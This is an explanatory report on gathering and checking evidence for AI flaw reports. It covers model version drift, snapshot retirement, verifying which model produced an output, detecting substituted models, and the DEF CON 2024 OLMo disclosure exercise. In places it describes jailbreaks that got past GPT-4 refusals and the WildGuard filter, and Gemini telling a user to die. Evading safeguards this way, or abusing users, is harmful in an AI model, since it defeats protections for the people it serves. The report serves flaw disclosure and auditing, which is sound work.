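| Answered the same questions inside a widely shared jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safety training) | 78% | 31% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once the researchers had removed other text | 52% | 70% |

With 100 questions in the refusal test, the 95% Wilson intervals are 14% to 30% for March and 2% to 11% for June, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On a set of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

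Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability, after many readers had taken the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. A model acquires its abilities mainly in pre-training, which is long and expensive, and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Later fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly, and affects which abilities the model displays in response to a given prompt.

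They also faulted the first version of the prime-number test because all 500 of its numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime and the June model called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both models were guessing, and that the apparent collapse in accuracy came from a change in which answer the model usually guessed.

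The table's figures come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The June result supports the objection, because that model labelled almost 99% of the numbers composite and so scored close to 50%. The March model scored 84%, which is too high for a model that always answers "prime". It probably scored this well because Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5, and the model apparently classified these easy ones correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factors below 30.

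When a flaw seems to disappear, it matters whether the update changed the model's abilities or only its behaviour. The distinction makes no difference to someone harmed by an answer, since a flaw is a matter of behaviour. The June version of GPT-4 answered only 5% of the sensitive questions when researchers asked them plainly, but 31% when they added a jailbreak, so it could still produce many of the answers it normally withheld. If a reported prompt stops working after an update, the developer may have suppressed the behaviour for that wording without removing the ability.

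A change in style can also look like a new flaw or a fix. The June model's code was better than the March model's, but it came with formatting marks that stopped it from running. The June model also refused sensitive questions in one short sentence, while the March model had written a paragraph. A tester's search for phrases from the old refusals could misjudge the new ones and show a false change in the failure rate.

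### Aliases and snapshots

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions because OpenAI offered both as snapshots. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a new version, after which the old version may not be available under any name. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, points to the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recorded updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. A reporter who tested chat-latest on 6 October and a developer who repeated the test on 8 October would have used different versions.

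The changelog calls chat-latest a "snapshot" that "will be regularly updated", so the word "snapshot" doesn't guarantee a fixed version, and a reporter has to check whether the provider promises one. The alias's definition also changed between June and October, from the latest of ChatGPT's Instant models to the latest model available to subscribers on four paid plans.

Other aliases can be misleading in different ways. The name gpt-5.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user lists gpt-4o as an alias for the August 2024 snapshot, although there is also one from November 2024. It is safest to request a dated name. But the changelog entries that announced the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models give only undated names, so a reporter should at least record the time of every run on these models.

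Kirgis and colleagues found a large change in behaviour behind the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. They based their test on the benchmark SpiralBench, and compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's mid-August results for the same 14 openers. The model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and about the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results changed little, so a difference in test method is a less likely explanation. GPT-5 graded both sets of gpt-5-chat-latest results, so the reversal doesn't come from switching to human graders. However, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, neither this study nor similar earlier ones report how small a change they could have detected.

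### When a version is withdrawn

A snapshot stays fixed only as long as the provider offers it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews. It can move faster for safety or compliance reasons. But on 14 October 2026 it gave notice that snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

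Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. OpenAI now keeps them longer. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and its alias, gpt-5, are both due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the snapshot's release. A developer had asked in the forum thread *Clarification needed* whether the alias for the smaller GPT-5 mini would outlive its snapshot, and OpenAI's list now gives the same shutdown date for both.

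A company can also remove a model from an app but keep it in the API. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that subscribers would lose access to GPT-5.5 in all three products on 14 October 2026, while developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI's later list of API shutdowns includes a special cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 itself. Someone who found a flaw in GPT-5.5 while using ChatGPT can therefore still test the model through the API, but no longer with the parts that ChatGPT adds.

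Once a version has gone from both the app and the API, a reporter can't collect new evidence about it. A reporter who saw 3 failures in 20 runs can't narrow the estimated failure rate beyond 5% to 36%, try a different wording, or run the old and new versions side by side to check a claimed fix. The reporter can still give the recipient saved outputs to judge again, which is another reason to keep them all. Copies stored on the provider's site may also become unavailable. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its store of reusable prompts and its Evals service for running tests.

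The provider may be able to repeat a test on a retired model when the reporter no longer can. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so it evidently doesn't delete every retired model immediately. If the provider can still run the model, the model's retirement is a weak reason to close a report.

### Whether providers should announce changes

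Providers have some good reasons for not announcing every change in advance. The clearest is that some changes are urgent. When OpenAI altered GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, a notice period would only have prolonged the harm. Detailed notices could also help attackers. If a provider says that its filter now catches a certain kind of request, attackers learn what used to get through and can look for variations. Those variations are more likely to work than they would be with an ordinary software bug, because fine-tuning often hides an ability without removing it. Providers also make a great many changes, most of which have no effect that a user would notice.

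Undocumented changes to hosted models cause problems for people who build on them. In July 2023, Willison, a software developer, asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes every few months in undocumented ways. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that users come to trust a behaviour, which then changes without their knowledge and makes a whole application misbehave. Kirgis and colleagues think reliable audits require openness about updates, since a result may no longer apply the day after the test.

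After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. It partly does this for API users through the changelog entries for chat-latest, which give the date of each switch but don't describe how the new version behaves.

The reasons for secrecy mostly concern advance notice and technical detail, so they are much weaker against a log that providers fill in after each change. The log would give the time of the change, the models and the part affected, and the share of requests it reached. For GPT-4o in April 2025, it would have needed only a few lines to cover the rollout, the new prompt and the rollback. From an entry such as "input filter updated, 14:00", attackers would learn little that they couldn't learn by retrying their prompts, while someone reporting a flaw would learn why the failure stopped at 14:00. If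 even that entry seemed risky during an urgent fix, the provider could delay it until the fix had reached every server.

A log could have listed the routine traffic change of 29 August 2025, which made the misrouting that began on 5 August much worse. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, and Anthropic admits that it didn't immediately connect the two. Users who could see when the change happened might have made the connection sooner. A log can't list faults that the provider hasn't noticed, such as the original misrouting.

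## Establishing which system produced an output

Anyone can fake a conversation, so a flaw report has to show that the named service produced the output. The recipient also needs to know whether the service has changed since then. Outsiders can sometimes tell by comparing old answers with new ones.

### Screenshots, links and logs

| Evidence | What it proves | Whose help it needs | How it can mislead or disappear |
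|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Very little by itself | Nobody's | The user can edit the page or the picture |
| Exported chat | Little, unless the provider confirms it | The provider's | The user can edit the file |
| Share link | The provider's website holds this chat | The provider's, to host the page | The link may leave out context, expire or be deleted |
| Request or session identifier | The provider handled this request | The provider's, to search its logs | The provider may delete the logs |
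| Signed response | The provider issued exactly this text | The provider's, to sign it | A thief could sign fakes with a stolen key |
| Proof of a web session | The website sent this text | A third party's, but not the provider's | The user and the third party could collude |

A screenshot is the easiest evidence to collect and also the easiest to fake, because web browsers have built-in tools that let anyone rewrite the text on a page before capturing it. A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it shows only part of the chat. If the user had earlier told the model to answer the next question with an insult, a screenshot of only the question and the insult would appear to show a serious flaw.

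A share link opens a copy of the chat on the provider's own website, so the reporter can't alter the text. A forger would need a lookalike website, and OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises readers to check that a link uses the chatgpt.com domain. But ChatGPT users can share a single response without the rest of the conversation, which hides any earlier message that asked for it. Users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, can create "Gems", versions with custom instructions, and can leave those instructions out when they share a chat they had with one. A recipient should therefore ask for the whole chat and any custom instructions.

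Share links don't last either. Google deletes them after six months by default, or sooner if the user deletes any part of the shared chat. Duck.ai links expire after 30 days, according to DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*. ChatGPT links have no expiry setting, but they stop working if the user deletes the chat or the account. A recipient who saves a copy as soon as the link arrives has a record that doesn't depend on the reporter's honesty. People who find a flaw at work may be unable to share a link outside their organisation. Only members of a company's ChatGPT workspace can open links from it, and Google (2026) keeps public sharing of Gemini chats off by default for organisations.

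Many APIs return an identifier with each response. If the reporter includes it, the provider can find the request in its logs and may also be able to see which version, filters and servers handled it. This is the only evidence in the table that could identify all those parts, but outsiders can't check what the provider reports. Some providers can't look up the request, such as DuckDuckGo, which encrypts Duck.ai chats so that it can't read them. The organiser of a test can avoid the problem by recording every exchange, as happened at the DEF CON event.

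A provider could also sign its responses by using a secret key to compute a short code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key could check that nobody had altered the text, even after the provider had deleted its logs. The signature would need to cover the prompt, the model name and the time as well as the answer. It would prove only that the provider issued the text under that name, because a misrouted request would also get a valid signature.

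The encryption that protects websites doesn't let users prove to others what a site sent. During a visit, the browser and the server share the same secret keys, so a user could encrypt a fake page that looked just as genuine. The TLSNotary protocol prevents this by splitting the browser's side of the keys between the user and a third party, the notary, so that neither can forge a page alone. The website doesn't need to cooperate. If the provider still stores an old chat, the user can reopen it and prove its contents this way. The proof doesn't show which model wrote the text.

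### The Gemini chat of November 2024

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that Gemini called him a burden on society and told him to die. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that the user shared screenshots on Reddit and a direct link to the conversation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* preserves the link's address.

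The link let strangers read the chat on Google's own website and look for a message that might have provoked the reply. Some people on Reddit and other forums still suspected manipulation, but Reddy said he had done nothing to cause it. Google didn't dispute that the reply was genuine. It told CBS News that language models can sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. Google did not answer questions about whether users could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

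In another statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said this seemed to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". Google said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation while it investigated.

The evidence that other people got similar replies is thin. Anyone with a Gemini share link can normally continue the chat from their own account. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes posts on X by people who saw more such replies after someone continued this chat. One user wrote that they appeared "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" in the message, and that waiting briefly or switching accounts made them stop. PPC Land calls this independent verification, but it cites only social media posts.

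When someone continues the chat, the model's earlier abuse also makes further abuse more likely, so the posts reveal little about how often Gemini would abuse a student in a new chat about ageing. Disabling continuation allowed Google to protect users, but it also removed the easiest way for outsiders to investigate. They could still retype the messages in a new chat, but Google didn't identify the model version in its statements, so a polite answer could have been due to a fix, a different version or chance.

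The link and Google's response are good evidence that Gemini produced this reply once, but not of how often it would do so.

### Recomputing an output from the weights

A share link identifies the service but not the weights behind it. Someone with a copy of the weights can check whether they produced the answer by running the model on the prompt and finished answer together and computing its scores at every position. This is much faster than generating the answer, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can score all the tokens of a finished text at once.

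The recomputed scores rarely match exactly because of rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes the differences to details of the arithmetic in Nvidia's GPUs that are left unspecified. A verifier therefore has to distinguish harmless rounding from the effects of a different model or different settings.

*DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check which system produced an output. The provider states the weights, number format, temperature, top-p and seed it used. With the seed, the verifier can repeat the random draws and predict each token. The verifier assumes that the provider told the truth and that rounding explains every mismatch, then rejects this assumption if the mismatches are too large. Rounding could explain a mismatch between two nearly tied tokens, such as "know" and "have" in Yuan and colleagues' example, but it would be a poor explanation for a token to which the verifier's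 copy of the model gave a one-in-a-million chance.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal numbers while it generates the answer. The record is a kind of hash, or digital fingerprint, that stays similar when the numbers are similar. An ordinary hash would not work because the smallest rounding difference changes it completely. Each record takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the space the numbers themselves would need. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the number format, with no false alarms. These results cover only the changes the developers tried.

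*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with help from untrusted computers and used TOPLOC to check their work. Verification was up to 100 times faster than generation. The checkers could save more time by examining only random batches, because the computers' owners couldn't predict which batches would be checked.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that if a verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest provider could use them to hide messages in outputs or run secret computations. Cankaya showed that a verifier with the right information about how the provider ran the model can reproduce the numbers exactly. The verifier doesn't need the same hardware, because Cankaya's software can imitate several types of Nvidia GPU. Rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer.

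If the flaw is in a downloadable model, the recipient can run a simple version of this check by computing how likely the model is to produce the reported output with the reported prompt and settings. If the model would almost never produce that text, the reporter has probably named the wrong model, left out part of the prompt or invented the output.

### Why outsiders can't recompute closed models

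TOPLOC and DiFR both require the verifier to have the weights, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models. Researchers have proposed ways to check a closed model without revealing its weights, but all of them need the provider's cooperation.

One approach uses cryptography to prove that a computation was correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test in which an ordinary processor checked a proof in 46 seconds without the model's weights. But the whole process took about 13.9 hours for a single answer, and the proof covered only five of the computation's 163 chunks. If one chunk were wrong, a random choice of five would include it 3% of the time.

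*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work of verification by checking only some requests. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and later asks the provider to prove how far its answers were from what the claimed model would produce. Rounding makes individual results noisy, but over many requests an honest provider's results form a different pattern from a dishonest provider's.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes trusted execution environments as the most robust option. These are sealed parts of a processor that protect a program and its data from tampering, even by the machine's owner. The hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of what it is running. Users then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider. On a small Llama model, the protection reduced a server's total output by less than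 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines such hardware with recomputation. The provider records parts of its work, and the client recomputes some of those parts inside the sealed environment, allowing for rounding differences.

Attestations would suit flaw reports well because the recipient only needs to know whether the weights are the same, and doesn't need to see them. If each attestation included a hash, a short code computed from the weights, a reporter and a developer could compare hashes. The attestation would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and router, since these could differ even if the weights matched.

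### Comparing old answers with new ones

Without the provider's cooperation, outsiders can store a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with answers to the same prompts collected later. Individual answers vary by chance, so outsiders must compare the two distributions of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this that needs only the text of the answers.

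The tester first chooses the prompts. For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia. The tester then collects an average of ten answers per prompt from both a reference system and the system under test, or about 250 answers from each. Each answer is up to 50 tokens long. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.

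Next, the tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the similarity of the pair. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer)

Suppose each answer is one token long. The old system answers "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, and the new one answers "Sorry" 40% of the time and "Sure" 60%. Two old answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two new answers match 52% of the time, and an old and a new answer match 46% of the time. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46, or 0.18. If the system hadn't changed, the MMD would be close to zero.

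Finally, the tester has to decide whether chance could explain the result. One way is to pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. Repeating this many times shows how large the MMD gets when the groups differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

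Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the share of real differences it detects, on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory and computation. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

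The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This was true even when the model had trained on code and the prompts came from Wikipedia, because the training affected answers on unrelated subjects. The test detected swaps between different models more reliably, missing only some between members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each being one model as offered by one company. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each of which offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. To avoid penalising a company for a reasonable choice of number format, the researchers counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions of Meta's weights. They also lowered the threshold from 5% to 1%. Even so, 11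 of the 31 endpoints counted as different. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers also seemed less varied than the original's. This might be due to a different sampling setting rather than different weights, but the test can't distinguish between them. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest, and the company did not see the results before publication.

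Counting matches by position requires little computation, but it can miss a complete change in meaning. Suppose the old system outputs "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, dangerous" the other half, while the new one outputs "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is zero, even though the new system never produces either of the old answers.

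### Tracking token probabilities

Changes can happen at any time, and collecting hundreds of answers every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper signal in the token probabilities that some APIs return. They send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These figures fluctuate with server rounding, so the researchers average each token's figure over several requests. They then compare the averages from two periods:

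S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logarithms for token i in the earlier and later periods. Random regrouping, as in Gao and colleagues' test, shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. One letter of input is usually enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights, which slightly shifts its scores for almost any text.

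Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The score in the table is the probability that a method finds a larger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
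| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Tracking probabilities could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It could also reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while model equality testing could do so only when half the weights were removed. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with any of the three methods.

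The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Their threshold was strict, so they probably missed smaller changes. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights, so a company may change its hosted version of a model even when anyone can download the weights.

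The researchers had no independent confirmation of these changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method works only if the API returns probabilities. In 2025, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them. OpenAI advises removing the setting that requests probabilities when using its newest reasoning models, which implies that those models don't return them.

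*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for the highest score. At a low temperature, a tiny change in either score then noticeably changes the tokens' probabilities. If two tokens are tied at temperature 0.1 and one gains 0.1 points, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. In the earlier example, in which "Sorry" led "Sure" by 4 points at temperature 1, the same gain would raise the probability of "Sure" only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones and performs about as well as the best methods that use probabilities. But it needs a low temperature, which users can't set on several recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

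*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests endpoints repeatedly and divides each one's history into stable periods separated by changes. In controlled tests, it detected changes to the model, its version, its number format and the server software. If someone published such histories for popular models, a person reporting a flaw could check whether the endpoint appeared to change between the flaw's discovery and the developer's test.

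### Resellers and mixed answers

Deliberate substitution is harder to detect than an ordinary update, because a dishonest company can try to hide it. It might sell access to an expensive model but send some requests to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect this. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well, since it may give only its family name, and a system prompt can instruct it to give a different name. The classifiers they trained to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals did no better than guessing.

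Model equality testing failed when a company mixed answers from the real model and a substitute. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized version, the test reported a difference about 5% of the time, which is how often it would do so if nothing had changed. Anthropic's accidental misrouting affected only 16% of answers even in its worst hour, so the test would probably have missed the fault if those answers had differed as slightly as a quantized model's.

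A provider can also recognise a well-known test prompt and send it to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users works reliably against a provider determined to cheat.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to official models. In a statistical test, answers from one seller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to sets of mathematics and science questions differed from those of OpenAI's own versions. Someone who finds a flaw through such a seller may be testing a model that OpenAI doesn't offer under that name. The researchers also warn that passing the test doesn't prove a seller is honest, because the test covers only the answers they sampled.

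*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to identify the model a reseller has substituted, as well as detect the substitution. Its method builds a reference fingerprint for each of 16 models, then estimates which model the reseller is using and what share of requests go to the substitute. Building the references requires access to the genuine version of each model. For a flaw report, the simplest precaution is to repeat the test through the provider's own API or, if that isn't possible, to name the reseller.

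### Differences that a comparison can't explain

All these comparisons need answers from before the change, and nobody can collect those afterwards, so anyone who finds a flaw should store answers to some neutral prompts the same day. Ten answers to each of 25 prompts should cost little on most models. Collecting the set twice is worthwhile because the difference between the two sets shows how much the answers vary when the system hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test of this kind.

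Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% threshold would report about 18 changes a year in a system that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring a very large jump in the statistic before they counted a change.

Detecting a real difference doesn't identify its cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt or a new type of GPU. In one of the 37 cases that Chauvin and colleagues found, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens. Such a change probably wouldn't affect a flaw. Even a larger difference may not matter for the task in question. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the same models on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed.

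A comparison can also miss a change that matters. If the provider updates an input filter to block the reported prompt, the failure stops, but the letter "x" and the Wikipedia extracts still pass through the filter, so the token probabilities and the answers look the same as before. The provider could also weaken a filter and create a new flaw without affecting either test.

The stored set of prompts should include the reported prompt and others on the same subject, with the failures counted separately. If the failure rate falls while the answers to neutral prompts stay the same, a narrow change, such as one to a filter, is more likely than a new model. If the answers to neutral prompts change too, the developer may have fixed the flaw or just switched models, and only the provider's records can show which.

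## What recipients accept as proof of a flaw

The developers and coordinators who receive flaw reports have to decide how much evidence to demand. They may spend time on flukes if they accept any single bad output, and may turn away rare but dangerous flaws if they insist on a high failure rate. The fullest public account of people making this decision comes from a two-day exercise in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

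### 200 reports in two days

The exercise was a public trial of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the process Cattell and colleagues had proposed. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a downloadable language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its partner in safety work, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money. Most of the paper's authors come from these two organisations, so it mostly gives the recipients' view.

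The organisers deliberately promised too much in the documentation. They claimed that OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard, a second model that checks prompts and answers, would stop the harmful ones. Participants got little guidance beyond a rubric with three criteria. A report had to concern something important (significance), support its argument with data (evidence) and show that the model's behaviour contradicted the documentation (consistency).

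Most participants typed their prompts into a web page run by Dreadnode, a security start-up. They then wrote a report arguing that the outputs contradicted the documentation. They refined the report with the panel, in person or through Bugcrowd, a company that manages payments for people who find bugs.

The software recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide unsuccessful attempts made in it or submit fake screenshots. Spot checks of the records exposed several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. The records may still have been incomplete, because anyone can download OLMo, and a participant could have searched for working prompts on a private copy first.

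Participants also had no tool for labeling each output as harmful or harmless, so they had to describe their verdicts in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues consider such a tool the most powerful improvement they could make. They had offered several automatic scoring methods, but these proved more confusing than useful.

While processing the reports, the panel discovered that its own system didn't work as it had expected. When WildGuard detected something harmful, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, which made the system easier to attack. Participants couldn't see this. Many of their reports were therefore evidence about one way of connecting the two models, and a developer who connected them differently might not have been able to reproduce the failures.

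### When one failing prompt is not enough

The panel didn't have time to examine 200 reports in full, since each one is a scientific argument and judging it resembles a small peer review. It sent most reports back after quick initial checks. It most commonly rejected reports for giving one example of a known kind of failure without showing a systematic flaw.

The panel worried that individual failures might reflect how people had chosen their examples. If 495 people each sent 100 harmful requests to a model that wrongly answered one in 1,000, they would collect about 50 genuine but unrepresentative harmful answers.

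Many participants came from software security, where one working exploit is normally enough to prove a flaw. The panel didn't want to discourage them, so during the first day it introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, along with a $500 prize for evidence of systematic failure. But participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, and they submitted large numbers of them for the $50 prize. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure.

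The paper follows one participant, whom it calls the "security engineer", through these changes. He first submitted single prompts that produced harmful answers, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 prize helped him, but he relied heavily on jailbreaks and was frustrated again when the panel excluded them. After several discussions with the panel, he produced more systematic evidence that people could get past WildGuard, which won him two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". He earned $2,350 in total, which implies that his single prompts earned $350, or seven $50 prizes.

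McGregor and colleagues believe that one participant would not have won the larger prizes without both the small payments and the higher standard that followed. This is the panel's impression of a single person, though it had watched him work for two days. McGregor and colleagues recommend that companies aim their reporting programmes at systematic flaws but also recognise single examples, within limits.

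A "systematic" failure can be frequent, meaning that the same prompt produces it in most runs, or broad, meaning that many different prompts produce it. A failure that a prompt produces in 95 runs out of 100 is frequent, but it may depend on a single odd phrase. If a method of disguising requests succeeds once on each of 30 unrelated subjects, the failure is broad, even if the method usually takes several attempts. The DEF CON panel was mainly interested in breadth. Other recipients have set their standards for frequency, so a report that satisfies one standard may fail the other.

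Another participant, a "policy researcher", needed neither kind of count. The researcher noticed that the documentation could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel then changed the documentation to exclude legal advice, but the model stayed the same. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users, and they mention two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. But the change helps only people who read the documentation, and it shows that a developer that writes its own standard can resolve a report by lowering that standard.

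The panel needed specialist knowledge for some decisions. It had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and it consulted legal experts on other reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This would be practical for a narrow product, but the developer of a general chatbot would have to prohibit many uses.

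### What reporting forms ask for

The DEF CON panel could question a participant in person, but most recipients have only what the reporter enters in a form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about their own form, also called FLARE-AI.

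The forms vary greatly in length. In the table, MITRE is a US non-profit whose ATLAS project collects attacks on AI systems, and CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency. The table gives ranges because some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9 to 20 |
| Google's AI reward programme | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 |
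| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 |

Even a long form can omit important details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, which determines the laws that apply. Claude, for example, comes in several versions, can be used with or without extended reasoning, and is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Yet most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A developer may then have to write back to ask which version failed, and the provider may have replaced that version by then.

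Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 that every report should identify the system, give times, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. They also wanted tags to help the recipient decide what to handle first. FLARE-AI, a later form with the same lead author, is less strict about evidence and makes reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistical measures optional.

In the consultation, reporters wanted a short form, and security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting. Recipients wanted enough detail to judge a report without writing back. As a compromise, FLARE-AI begins with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm, and shows only the fields that fit the answers. A reporter in a hurry can complete six fields, and a specialist can complete up to 30. The form also accepts "unknown" for details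 a reporter may not know, such as which model a chat app used.

This seems a sensible way to avoid losing reports, but nobody has measured how much each extra field deters people. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. Some useful evidence would also take little effort to give. A form could ask how many times the reporter tried the prompt and how many of those tries produced the failure. Someone who saw the failure once, by accident, could enter 1 and 1 in a few seconds. The recipient would learn far more from those two numbers than from a word such as "rare", and would be less likely to read too much into a single example.

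Providers could supply other details themselves. Several developers asked for something easier than making reporters type in a session identifier, such as an automatically generated link. A "report" button inside a chat app could attach the identifier, model version and time, so the user wouldn't need to know them.

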